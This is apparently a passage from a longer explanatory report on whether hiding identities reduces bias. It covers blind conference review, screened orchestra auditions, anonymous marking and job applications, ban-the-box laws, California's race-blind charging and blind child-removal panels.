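In the trial by Pleskac and colleagues, showing reviewers the authors' names helped submissions with senior co-authors and hurt those whose first author was Asian rather than White. It also helped first authors who were PhD students, whereas at Cosyne it hurt students. The two trials measured slightly different things, since Uchida looked at the person who would give the talk and Pleskac and colleagues looked at the first author. Reviewers may also have made allowances for beginners in the Pleskac trial but worried about students' talks at Cosyne. Conferences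 therefore can't assume that blinding will help students.

The results for gender were mixed. Male first authors got slightly higher ratings than female ones under both systems, and the difference was larger when reviewers could not see names. But submissions with a larger share of male co-authors got lower ratings from blinded reviewers than from those who saw names. *Blinded versus unblinded review*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that blinding may stop reviewers from making allowances for under-represented groups, as it stopped the French recruiters.

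All of these effects were small compared with the disagreement between reviewers. The two systems agreed on only 40% of the top submissions, and much of the difference was noise. By Uchida's figures, 30% of the papers Cosyne accepted when reviewers saw names would have been rejected under blind review, but about 25 of those 30 percentage points came from individual reviewers' quirks. In INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), Pleskac suggests that conferences could accept this disagreement and draw lots among the best submissions.

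### Does blinding cost quality?

Uchida found no sign that names help reviewers choose better papers. Blind and non-blind scores predicted citations five years later equally well, and blind scores were, if anything, slightly better at predicting publication in influential journals. The papers that blind reviewers would have chosen were about as good on average as the ones reviewers chose when they could see names.

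Uchida can rule out a loss from blinding of more than five citations per paper, but the average paper had only 26, so a loss of a tenth would have gone unnoticed. Famous names may also attract citations regardless of merit. If so, citation counts overstate the quality of the papers chosen by reviewers who could see the names, and blind reviewers did better than the comparison suggests. Acceptance itself could also have raised a paper's citations, but Uchida compared papers just above and just below the cut-off and found no significant effect.

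Pleskac and colleagues similarly found that ratings with and without names predicted about equally well which submissions would be published. Neither the ratings nor the authors' characteristics predicted how good the accepted talks were. This casts some doubt on the Cosyne reviewers' belief that students give duller talks, although the evidence comes from a different conference and doesn't cover people whose submissions were rejected.

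The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference, switched to double-blind review in 2018 without randomising, so it provides weaker evidence. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) analysed 5,027 submissions from before and after the change and found that the most prestigious authors got significantly lower scores afterwards. Papers rejected under the old system were also later cited more than papers rejected under the new one, which suggests that blind reviewers were better at spotting weak work. But the papers come from different years, and other things may have changed too.

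None of these studies found that blinding made selection worse, but they all concern short or full papers, which reviewers can judge on their content. A funder also has to decide whether a team can carry out a plan, and a track record may be more useful for that.

### Why prestige effects look steadier than gender effects

Huber and colleagues (2022) tested for prestige bias by inviting about 3,300 researchers to review a single paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those invited without a name were then randomly assigned a version of the paper. Of these reviewers, 23% recommended rejecting the version that named only Smith, compared with 48% for the anonymous version and 65% for the version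 that named only Inoua.

Other trials point the same way:

- Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, randomised the review of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*. By Uchida's calculation from these figures, blinding narrowed the gap in acceptance rates between top-20 institutions and the rest from 13.5 percentage points to 11.5. The change came mostly from universities just below the very top, where acceptance fell from 20.9% to 13.4%.
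- Tomkins and colleagues (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, had each paper at a computer science conference reviewed both ways. Reviewers who saw names were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. Uchida notes that reviewers there had some choice over which papers they got, which may account for part of the difference.
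- An orthopaedics journal sent out a made-up study and received 119 reviews. As Tomkins and colleagues recount, reviewers liked it significantly better when they saw the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.
- The journal *Functional Ecology* randomised about 3,700 submissions over three years. According to The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024), its editors concluded that ordinary review favours authors from wealthy countries and those with better English.

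By contrast, Blank found no significant difference between men and women in the effect of blinding, and the results of Uchida and of Pleskac and colleagues are unclear or mixed.

The lack of a significant gender effect is partly due to the small share of women in the sample. Women submitted only 23% of the Cosyne papers and led the labs behind 17%, whereas students and non-students were about equally common. After adjusting for differences between papers and between reviewers, Uchida estimates that blinding helped women who submitted papers by 0.26 points relative to men. That is almost as much as the 0.29 points for lower-ranked institutions, but the margin of error includes zero, so a sizeable effect remains possible but unconfirmed.

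Reviewers also have more reason to agree about prestige than about gender. Almost everyone takes a Nobel prize as a good sign, and the NIH ask reviewers to consider the investigator and the institution, but nobody asks them to consider gender. Some reviewers may therefore favour men and others women, as recruiters can, and the net bias can easily differ between fields and decades. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the evidence, describes biases in peer review as highly sensitive to context.

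Prestige is correlated with race and origin, though it isn't a sensitive attribute in the usual legal sense. Nakamura and colleagues point out that reputation, networks and institutional standing tend to favour White scientists, so hiding these factors could narrow a racial gap even if reviewers don't react to race.

Hiding names also leaves some of the gender gap in place. In blinded review at the Gates Foundation, women's research proposals got lower scores than men's. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* attributes much of this gap to differences in how often men and women used broad and narrow words. The wording that earned higher scores didn't predict better research afterwards. Among applicants who won funding, women later increased their scientific output by more than men did.

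## What happened when orchestras, schools and employers changed their rules

A trial usually covers only judges who agreed to take part, and it ends before applicants have time to react. When an institution permanently changes its rules, the new rules also cover judges who dislike them and may, over the years, change who applies. Researchers can compare decisions from before and after the change, or compare institutions that made it with institutions that didn't.

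These comparisons are less trustworthy than randomized trials because nobody randomly assigned applicants to blind judges. According to a column in The Japan Times, when reviewers stopped seeing who had written each proposal for time on the Hubble Space Telescope, women's proposals did better than men's for the first time in 18 years of records. Blinding is a plausible cause, but an unusually strong set of proposals from women could have produced the same result.

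A comparison group helps separate the effect of a screen from other changes over the same period. Suppose women's success rate rises by eight percentage points at orchestras that put up a screen and by three at orchestras that don't. The difference-in-differences method attributes the extra five points to the screen. This is right only if women's success rate would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. The estimate will be wrong if the orchestras with screens were already becoming friendlier to women, or if the screen attracted different applicants.

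### Auditions behind a screen

Until about 1980, none of the five highest-ranked American orchestras had more than 12% women. Conductors had mostly picked new players themselves, often from among the students of a few teachers. In the 1970s and 1980s, most major orchestras began to advertise openings widely and let their own members sit on the audition committee. Most also hid the candidates behind a screen, at least in the first round. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, tried to separate the effect of the screen from the effects of the other changes.

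The screen was a heavy cloth hung from the ceiling or a large room divider. Some orchestras rolled out a carpet so that the committee couldn't recognise a woman by her footsteps. Elsewhere the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the footsteps himself. Candidates had a number instead of a name and played set excerpts for five to ten minutes. Musicians told Goldin and Rouse that committee members who tried to guess who was playing were usually wrong, so a screened audition probably revealed much less about who the candidate was than a redacted résumé does.

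An audition has a preliminary round, sometimes a semifinal, and a final. Goldin and Rouse collected the records of 309 auditions at eight orchestras, which covered 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds. A screen hid the musicians from the committee in 84% of the preliminary rounds but only 17% of the finals.

Going by the raw figures, the screen seems to have hurt women. Their success rate was 2.2 percentage points lower than men's in auditions that were blind throughout, and 0.6 points higher in the other auditions.

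Goldin and Rouse attribute this to a change in who applied. Suppose ten strong women audition without a screen and three advance. The orchestra then puts up a screen, and twenty weaker women also audition. If four of the strong women and two of the weaker ones advance, the screen has helped the strong women, but women's overall success rate has fallen from 30% to 20%.

Goldin and Rouse dealt with this by looking at musicians who had played the same kind of round both with and without a screen. The table shows how often these musicians advanced or, in the last two rows, won.

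| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Whole audition | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Goldin and Rouse wrote that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%. This matches the rise from 19.3% to 28.6% in the first row.

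In the semifinals, however, screens lowered women's chances of advancing, and this held across instruments, periods and orchestras. Goldin and Rouse suggest that committees may have been favouring women at this stage. A screen would prevent that by hiding which candidates were women, much as the French recruiters lost the chance to help minority candidates.

Goldin and Rouse also used the membership lists of eleven orchestras to estimate that introducing a screen made a new member 7.5 percentage points more likely to be a woman. Women's share of new members had risen from about 10% before 1970 to about 35%, so the screen would account for 30% of the rise. Goldin and Rouse (1997) had estimated 30% to 55% in an earlier version of the paper.

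### What survives of the orchestra study

Politicians and TED speakers cited the study, and many people repeated the 50% figure as if it applied to a woman's chance of getting the job. The study came under heavy criticism nineteen years after publication. In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, Pallesen pointed out that the raw figures favour men when there is a screen, and that only one of the at least eight tests in the main table of estimates passed the usual 5% threshold. That test's p-value was 0.042, which rises to 0.33 when corrected for eight tests.

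The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that the data were too noisy for strong conclusions. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* quotes his objection to "making a big deal about point estimates when the standard errors are so large". According to Hot Air (2019), he also had trouble finding support for the 50% figure.

Goldin replied in the Japan Times column that the 50% figure comes only from people who auditioned both with and without a screen, and applies only to certain rounds. She said a screen may attract different applicants, so following the same people gives a kind of natural experiment.

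This is a good answer to the argument from raw figures, but it doesn't make the estimates more precise. Few musicians played both with and without a screen. In the finals, the women who did won 4 of 17 attempts with a screen and 2 of 23 without one. After adjusting for the year and other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen improved women's chances relative to men's by 11 percentage points in preliminaries with no semifinal to follow, with a 95% margin of error of 13 points. For finals, the estimate is 33 points, give or take 35. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, even without a correction for multiple tests.

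The screen's effect is also hard to separate from other differences between orchestras. In the same-person comparison, the preliminary rounds without a screen all came from one orchestra, which may have treated women differently for other reasons. Goldin and Rouse therefore ran another analysis of three orchestras that had switched to a screen. When they compared the same people at the same orchestra, the screen helped women by 4 points relative to men, give or take 8. Without the same-person comparison, it hurt women by 7 points, give or take 4.

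Whether the screen seems to help or hurt women thus depends on if weaker women started to apply. Goldin and Rouse think this is the obvious explanation for the raw figures but say they couldn't show it empirically. If it is wrong, the raw figures deserve more weight, and they would mean that committees had favoured women when there was no screen.

For the whole audition, the estimated benefit to women is 1 percentage point, give or take 2.5. A true gain of one point would be large, since less than 3% of candidates won, but the estimate is also consistent with no effect or some harm. The study is weak evidence that screens helped women get hired, and it doesn't justify citing the 50% figure as a general effect. But the critics haven't shown that screens had no effect, or that orchestras treated women fairly before using them.

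A screen may also be worth having for other reasons. Orchestras adopted it partly to stop conductors from choosing their own students. Some critics, such as Tommasini in *To make orchestras more diverse, end blind auditions*, now want to remove the screen so that orchestras can see who is playing and become more diverse.

### A screen can help either sex

Newer data suggest that the effect may not be the same for all women. *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 322 competitions at 13 French orchestras, mostly from the 2010s, to examine whether committees favour the sex they are used to seeing on an instrument. Women are common among flautists and violinists but rare among trombonists and tuba players.

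Parodi and colleagues looked only at rounds that followed a blind round, so that bias in an unscreened previous round couldn't have distorted the group. In the remaining 1,339 performances, they compared women with men, with and without a screen, on instruments with different shares of women.

The table shows a woman's odds of advancing as a multiple of a man's, calculated from their model. Odds are the chance of advancing divided by the chance of not advancing.

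| Share of women among players of the instrument | With a screen | Without a screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Committees favoured the sex that was more common on the instrument when they could see the player, but the rarer sex did better behind a screen. Parodi and colleagues think this is because girls who take up the trombone are discouraged more than boys, so only the best girls persist long enough to audition. The rarer sex's advantage behind a screen is less certain than the finding that committees judge differently when they can see the player.

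The direction of the bias varied by instrument, which would not have happened if committees had favoured one sex throughout. A change in who applies is also a less likely explanation here than in the American study, because it would have to bring in weaker women on some instruments and weaker men on others. French orchestras have so few vacancies that musicians have strong reason to attend even auditions without a screen, and each orchestra sets one policy for all instruments. However, only 13 of about 30 permanent orchestras had kept usable records, and nobody assigned the screens at random.

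These results may help explain why the American estimates are so unclear. An average for all women combines instruments where a screen helps them with instruments where it hurts them.

### Marking exams with and without names

Schools also provide comparisons, because the same pupil often gets marks from a teacher who knows them and an examiner who doesn't. As Parodi and colleagues recount, Lavy (2008) compared the marks teachers gave during the year with results in an anonymous national exam. Boys did relatively worse when the teacher knew them, both in subjects associated with girls and in those associated with boys.

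Breda and co-authors studied French competitive exams, which start with an anonymous written test and end with an oral one. In fields dominated by men, such as maths and physics, women moved up the ranking between the written test and the oral. If the orals could have been anonymous too, these women would presumably have lost places.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the name. A teacher's mark may reflect behaviour and attendance, and an oral exam tests different skills from a written one. Parodi and colleagues add that men and women may respond differently to high stakes, and that an oral panel choosing among excellent candidates may want to favour the rarer sex.

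Hinnerich, Höglin and Johannesson avoided the problem of different tests by having the same Swedish-language exam papers marked twice, once by the pupil's own teacher and once by someone who couldn't see the pupil's name. They found no sign of bias against boys. But teachers gave higher marks than the second markers did, and the difference was larger for pupils with a Swedish background than for those with a foreign background. In French middle schools, Terrier found that teachers favoured girls in maths when they knew whose work they were marking.

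Anonymous marking would therefore help boys in some of these schools and pupils of foreign origin in others. To find out who would gain, a school would need to have some of its own papers marked again without names.

### Anonymous applications in Gothenburg

Gothenburg, Sweden, tried anonymous applications from October 2004 to June 2006, mainly to help immigrants get municipal jobs. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) covers 3,529 applicants for 109 openings, many of them in pre-schools, schools and health care. Two city districts used anonymous forms, and a third district kept its usual procedure.

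The form asked about education and experience but told applicants not to name their school or university, because this would reveal where many immigrants came from. Managers used only the forms to choose whom to interview, and then received the full applications. The blinding was imperfect because about 11% of the forms named a place of education and managers recognised some of the applicants.

Eurofound reports the differences in the chance of an interview between applicants with similar qualifications, in percentage points:

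| | Ordinary applications | Anonymous applications |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −6.0 | +2.8 |
| Non-Western compared with Swedish applicants | −8.9 | −0.4 |

The gains in Gothenburg contrast with the losses for minority candidates in the French trial, perhaps because the French firms had volunteered. Gothenburg's district personnel offices also volunteered, but the managers who chose whom to interview had no direct say in whether to join. Of the managers who used the anonymous forms, 60% viewed them negatively. For the managers, the scheme was therefore closer to a compulsory one.

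The third district was an imperfect comparison. Nearly half of its residents were born abroad, compared with 15% and 28% in the other two, and its personnel office disliked anonymity, seeing it as an obstacle to hiring a diverse staff. If its managers were also more open to immigrants than managers elsewhere, the comparison understates the benefit of anonymity.

Openings with anonymous applications also attracted about half as many applicants, an average of 23 compared with 45, probably because the extra form took effort. The people who still applied may have differed from other applicants in ways the researchers couldn't see. Åslund and Nordström Skans compared applicants for the same opening and controlled in detail for how well each one's education and experience matched the advertisement, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

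Women also became more likely to get a job offer, but non-Western applicants did not. In the published version of the study, Aslund and Skans (2012) report that ethnic minorities were equally disadvantaged in job offers under both procedures. They suggest that ethnic discrimination may be harder to get around than gender discrimination.

Fath and colleagues expected the effects of blind screening to carry over to the interview, which seems to have happened for women but not for immigrants. The evidence on offers is thinner than on interviews because only about one applicant in twenty received an offer.

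### Hiding criminal records

Supporters of "ban the box" laws in the United States hoped that delaying the question about criminal records would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Employers can still see applicants' names, which can suggest race, so the laws make it possible to test whether employers use race as a substitute for the missing record.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or White name and whether he had a felony conviction.

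J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that employers who asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without. Among employers who had to remove the question under ban-the-box laws, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards.

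The employers don't seem to have guessed very carefully. Some of the invented applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who didn't finish high school, instead of a high school diploma. A GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does, but it made no difference to callbacks. Agan and Starr conclude that employers probably overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race. In the terms of the first section, this is statistical discrimination based on an inaccurate belief.

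Black men as a whole may not have lost out, even though the gap in callbacks widened. Black and White applicants in the experiment were equally likely to have a criminal record, but in real life Black applicants are more likely to have one. The law gives applicants with records a chance with employers who would have rejected them at once. Whether Black men gain overall depends on how many benefit in this way and how many lose callbacks because employers wrongly suspect them of having a record. Employers can also still reject someone after a callback, when they learn about the record.

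Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared employment in places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. They found that the laws lowered the chance of being employed by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%, for young Black men with little education. But Kreuze notes, in a summary published by PBS, that employment rose significantly for highly educated Black women and for older Black men with few skills.

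This result is now in dispute. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the record of which laws applied where and when. After the corrections, Doleac and Hansen's estimate from the Current Population Survey stayed about the same, but their estimate from the American Community Survey was no longer significant.

The American Community Survey is much larger, and Burton and Wasser say it had more power to detect an effect of the size found in the other survey. No such effect appeared in it, which casts serious doubt on the employment losses. Differences in who was sampled or how the surveys weight people don't seem to explain the conflicting results.

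The doubt doesn't extend to the callback experiment, which measured callbacks rather than employment. A young man who loses a callback from one employer may find work with another, so discrimination can increase without a visible fall in employment. Hiding records probably made some employers rely more on race, but it is unclear whether it left fewer young Black men in work.

### When managers couldn't see self-ratings

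Employers can also hide material that an employee's gender or background has influenced, while leaving the employee's identity visible. A multinational financial firm did this by accident in 2016, when a software fault hid employees' annual self-ratings from their managers for one review cycle. Managers normally saw these ratings before giving their own.

Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal studied the firm's reviews from 2015 to 2018. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of their results, women rated themselves lower than men did, and women of colour rated themselves lowest. If managers take self-ratings as a starting point, modest employees lose out even when the manager has no bias against their group. Hiding gender from the manager wouldn't correct this, because the manager would still start from the lower self-ratings.

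During the fault, managers' ratings fell on average and matched the self-ratings less closely, so managers had evidently been using the self-ratings. Yet the gaps by gender and race hardly changed. Managers appear to have relied instead on the previous year's rating, which earlier self-ratings had influenced.

Among new employees, who had no previous rating, women of colour did notably better when managers couldn't see their self-ratings, matching White men and women. Men of colour, who tended to rate themselves highly, lost the advantage this had given them. The fault affected the whole firm at once, so something else about 2016 could have contributed, but it would have to have changed newcomers' results in this way without changing the gaps among other employees.

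Even when self-ratings were hidden, managers tended to rate people of colour, especially Black employees in the United States, lower than White employees, so self-ratings weren't the only source of unequal scores. A firm could ask managers to record a first rating before they see either the self-rating or last year's score, though they would still know whom they were rating.

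## Blind decisions in prosecution and child protection

Prosecutors rely largely on a police officer's report to decide whether to charge someone, and officials who decide whether to take a child from its parents often work from a caseworker's notes. Prosecutors and these officials can decide without meeting the people involved, so an office can hide race from them for longer than an employer can hide it from an interviewer. But the officer and the caseworker usually knew the race of the people they wrote about, and hiding it from the reader doesn't remove any bias in what they wrote.

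### Two decisions on each case

In race-blind charging, a prosecutor decides on a case without knowing the suspect's race and then decides again with the full file. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, report on a pilot of this procedure in a large American district attorney's office, the office that prosecutes crimes for a county. Their software masks five kinds of information in the officer's account of the incident:

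- explicit mentions of race
- some physical descriptions, including hair and eye colour
- names and nicknames
- street addresses and neighbourhoods
- the names of police officers, because a prosecutor may remember where an officer is stationed

The software replaces each item with a label. It calls a woman who was attacked "Victim 1" throughout, so the prosecutor can still follow who did what. It keeps the word "black" in "black jacket". It also keeps people's sex, which can help a prosecutor judge whether a fight was one-sided.

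The review has four steps:

1. On the first working morning after the suspect is booked into jail, a prosecutor reads the redacted account, the proposed charges and basic facts such as the suspect's age.
2. The prosecutor chooses "charge", "probably charge", "probably discharge" or "discharge" and briefly explains the choice.
3. A day or two later, the same prosecutor reads the unredacted report, looks at any photos or video, and makes the final decision.
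4. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor has to write down why.

The final decision is therefore not blind. Prosecutors in the pilot changed their minds in 144 of 416 cases, mostly from charging to dismissing. New evidence probably explains much of this, but a prosecutor who has just learned the suspect's race can also find a respectable reason to switch, as the participants in Norton, Vandello and Darley's hiring experiment did. The first decision at least puts the prosecutor's reasoning on record, which makes it harder to change the criteria later without noticing.

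### How well the redaction hid race

To test the redaction, a member of the research team who knew the office's reports read redacted ones in pairs and guessed which one involved a Black suspect. The guesses had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a model given only the alleged offences. Redaction cannot in practice bring the AUC below 0.63, because a prosecutor has to know what the suspect is accused of, and some offences are more common in the files of one group than another.

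The table adds the share of a penalty that could survive, using the same formula as for résumés.

| Guesser and material | AUC | Share of a penalty that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Model, alleged offences only | 0.63 | 5% |
| Person, one redacted report at a time | 0.65 | 7% |
| Person, pairs of redacted reports | 0.70 | 12% |
| Model, redacted report and basic facts | 0.75 | 19% |
| Model, full file except the suspect's stated race | 0.92 | 50% |

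Redaction clearly hid a lot, and the human reader's score was not significantly above the floor. But there was only one reader, and the model's higher score means the redacted reports still held clues that the reader missed. A prosecutor with many years in the same county might notice some of them.

### Charging rates in the pilot

The researchers wanted a randomised trial, and their system selected up to 20 felony cases a day at random for blind review. But supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind step, so the cases reviewed blind weren't a purely random sample.

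Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the cases with a blind review and 52% of those without. After adjusting for the type of case, the suspect's history and the individual prosecutor, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4. The raw gap was larger for Hispanic suspects, at 68% with blind review and 51% without, but the researchers had inferred who was Hispanic from surnames. After adjustment, the effect of blind review did not differ significantly between groups.

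In the six years before the pilot, the office's prosecutors had charged Black, Hispanic and White suspects at similar rates, after the researchers adjusted for case details. Because there was little apparent bias to remove, the pilot could show that blind charging is feasible, but not whether it removes bias. With only about 400 blind reviews, it could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

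Prosecutors were harsher in the blind stage than in their final decisions on the same cases. In the blind stage, they favoured charging in 68% of cases. One possible explanation is that a defendant without a name gets less sympathy, as Sah and colleagues had worried. Prosecutors may also have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did. Or they may have chosen "probably charge" when unsure, to avoid later having to explain why they were charging someone they had first wanted to release.

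### California's law

In 2022 California's legislature voted unanimously to make race-blind charging compulsory, citing the proposal by Sah, Robertson and Baughman in the text of the law. Since January 2025, prosecutors throughout the state have had to make a first charging decision from a redacted report. The state's guidelines require them to remove only the "direct means" of identifying race, which are stated race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour or complexion, so locations can stay in the report.

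Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, examined how much difference this makes using 1,445 police reports from 36 states, each with one arrested person whose race was recorded. A language model rated how strongly each kind of clue in a report, from names to clothing and vehicles, suggested that the person was not White. They then predicted race from these ratings, leaving out the clues that a given redaction rule would hide. The AUCs for these predictions compare people arrested in the same county, because prosecutors always know which county they work in.

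| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.82 |
| What remains after the redaction the state requires | 0.70 |
| What remains if locations, hairstyle and eye colour are hidden too | 0.63 |
| Little more than the county and the alleged offences | 0.53 |

By the formula, about 12% of a penalty could remain under the state's minimum redaction and 5% under the fuller one. The margins of error of the two AUCs overlap slightly, and the calculation assumes that the software never misses anything it is meant to hide. Walia and colleagues also built the software that does the fuller redaction. Still, their suggestion that California add locations to its list seems sensible, since a prosecutor rarely needs a street name to decide whether the evidence supports a charge.

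That software, called bc2, now uses a language model, and prosecutors used it for at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Walia and colleagues checked it on 1,067 reports and found that 3.3% still contained a name, a mention of race or a physical description that it should have removed. An early version often missed police shorthand such as "B/M" for a Black male. Walia and colleagues would leave some clues in place, such as a victim's words in African-American Vernacular English, because a paraphrase would alter the evidence.

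A bigger gap in the law may be that it blinds only the decision whether to charge someone. The prosecutor chooses the specific charges later, with the full file. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite a study of 36,659 people in the federal system, in which Starr and Rehavi traced racial disparities in sentences mainly to prosecutors' initial choice of charges, especially charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence. If California's prosecutors behave similarly, the law leaves the more consequential choice unblinded.

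Offices may also exclude ten kinds of case:

- homicides
- hate crimes
- domestic violence and sex crimes
- gang crimes
- physical confrontations caught on video
- some abuse cases that depend on interviews with a child or with several victims or defendants
- financial crimes with too many documents to redact
- corruption and other public integrity cases
- cases the office itself helped to investigate
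- grand jury cases

The legislature reasoned that such cases depend more on forensic evidence or witness credibility, or that racial hostility is itself relevant to the charge. The exclusions cover many of the most serious crimes, but this may matter less than it seems to. Chohlas-Wood told Poggio (2025), in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, that prosecutors deliberate more over murder and rape anyway, and that blinding is more useful for decisions they make "casually and subconsciously".

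### Who pays for it

The law came without funding. San Francisco's district attorney said she needed another $1.4 million a year for software and seven staff, and her office still hadn't started when the law took effect. The law has no penalty for failing to comply, according to GovTech's *Shifting to ‘Race-Blind’ Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys’ Technology*. When Walia and colleagues asked all 58 counties in early 2025, 46 said they were using some redaction system, five said they weren't complying and seven didn't reply.

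The redaction software can be free, but blind review requires extra reading. Prosecutors told the researchers that it adds about 20% to the time they spend on a case, though this figure is based on their impressions rather than measurement.

Santa Clara County, Sutter County and the city of Sacramento asked the state to pay their costs, which varied widely. Santa Clara estimated $2.0 million for the 2024–25 financial year and $4.3 million for the next, much of it to connect computer systems. Sutter, a small county that hired a private company, estimated $39,160 for its first year. In Sacramento, secretaries redact reports by hand, and the two attorneys who make charging decisions need about 20 more hours a week between them.

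California's constitution generally requires the state to reimburse local governments for new programmes it imposes on them. In August 2026 the Commission on State Mandates, which rules on such claims, voted six to none to approve the claim for race-blind charging. Its decision, *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), covers costs from July 2023 for developing a process, redacting the officer's account, making the blind decision and keeping records. It doesn't cover the second review, which prosecutors had always done, or blind reviews of cases they were free to exclude. The three claimants estimated the statewide cost at $50 million.

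### The randomised trial

A much larger study should show whether blind charging changes decisions. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered the trial in April 2023 as *Blind Justice*. In a December 2024 update, they planned to include about 49,000 cases at five sites. A computer assigns each case at random to the ordinary procedure or the two-stage one. The main question is whether the two-stage procedure narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. They also planned to measure whether it changes the overall charging rate and how much time it takes. *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview published by Arnold Ventures, a funder of the trial, mentions offices in Missouri, Washington and California.

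Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but they gave no results, and the public registration has none either.

If the study finds no effect when the results appear, blinding may still have had a partial one. The researchers calculated an 81% chance of detecting a change if prosecutors normally charge Black and Hispanic people 2.75 percentage points more often and blinding removes 90% of that gap. If blinding removed only half of it, the chance would be roughly 35%. A partial effect is quite plausible because the final decision isn't blind.

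### Removing children from their families

The best-known claim for blinding in government comes from Nassau County, near New York City. According to Washington Monthly, a caseworker there investigates a report of abuse or neglect, then presents the case to a panel of supervisors and attorneys. If the panel thinks the child is unsafe at home, the attorneys ask a family court judge to approve a removal. Around 2010 the county began having caseworkers delete race, names and addresses from the notes they give the panel.

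The magazine reported that Black children's share of removals fell from 55% in 2011 to 27% in 2016. In a TED talk with more than a million views, the researcher Jessica Pryce gave a larger drop, from 57% to 21%. New York State then required all its counties to adopt the practice from October 2020.

The state's own figures look very different. Child Welfare Monitor's *The power of wishful thinking*, a post on a blog critical of the practice, published these shares:

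| Year | Black children's share of removals in Nassau County |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 45.2% |
| 2010 | 56.7% |
| 2012 | 45.5% |
| 2014 | 57.4% |
| 2016 | 37.1% |
| 2018 | 49.7% |
| 2020 | 49.5% |

The success story compares an unusually high year with an unusually low one, and the figure it gives for the low year is too low. By 2020 the share was higher than in 2009, before blinding began. The county removed 429 children in 2009 but only 91 in 2020, so chance alone can produce large swings. With 91 children, the share could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction, and by more if siblings were removed together. The fall of nearly 80% in removals also means that much else was changing.

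Pryce, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A case study in public child welfare*, interviewed 30 staff in two New York counties that had narrowed their racial gaps in foster care. In the county with blind panels, most participants thought the panels had helped, and some said a town's name could make colleagues think the worst of a family. But they also credited family meetings, support services and training. Over three years, Black children in that county went from being 15 times as likely as White children to enter foster care to 11 times as likely. In the other county, where staff credited different reforms, the ratio fell from 6 to 3 in one year. The interviews are useful evidence of how staff experienced blinding, but they can't show that it caused the change.

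*The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) was the first quantitative test of blind removals. It mainly studied Kent County, Michigan, which had adopted panels similar to Nassau's, though people sometimes treat it as a re-analysis of Nassau's figures. It found no evidence that blinding changed the racial gap in removal decisions, which was already small. Blinding did substantially increase the time before a removal, a serious drawback if a child is in danger.

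They concluded that most of the over-representation of Black children arises earlier, in who gets investigated. National figures fit this well. Liberty Street Economics (2023), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that child protection services investigate 53% of Black children and 28% of White children before they turn 18, and that 10% of Black children and 5% of White children spend time in foster care. The ratio of foster care to investigation is about 19% for Black children and 18% for White children, so the two groups are about equally likely to enter foster care once an investigation has begun.

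Similar removal rates don't prove that investigators are even-handed. Suppose they remove 10 of every 100 children they investigate in each group. If people report Black families on weaker grounds, fewer of the investigated Black children are in real danger, so equal removal rates mean harsher treatment of Black families. *Racial Discrimination in Child Protection* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this in nearly 220,000 investigations. The agency had assigned cases to investigators almost at random, which helped the researchers compare children with the same risk of later maltreatment. At the same risk, Black children were 1.7 percentage points, or 50%, more likely to enter foster care, and the whole difference came from White investigators.

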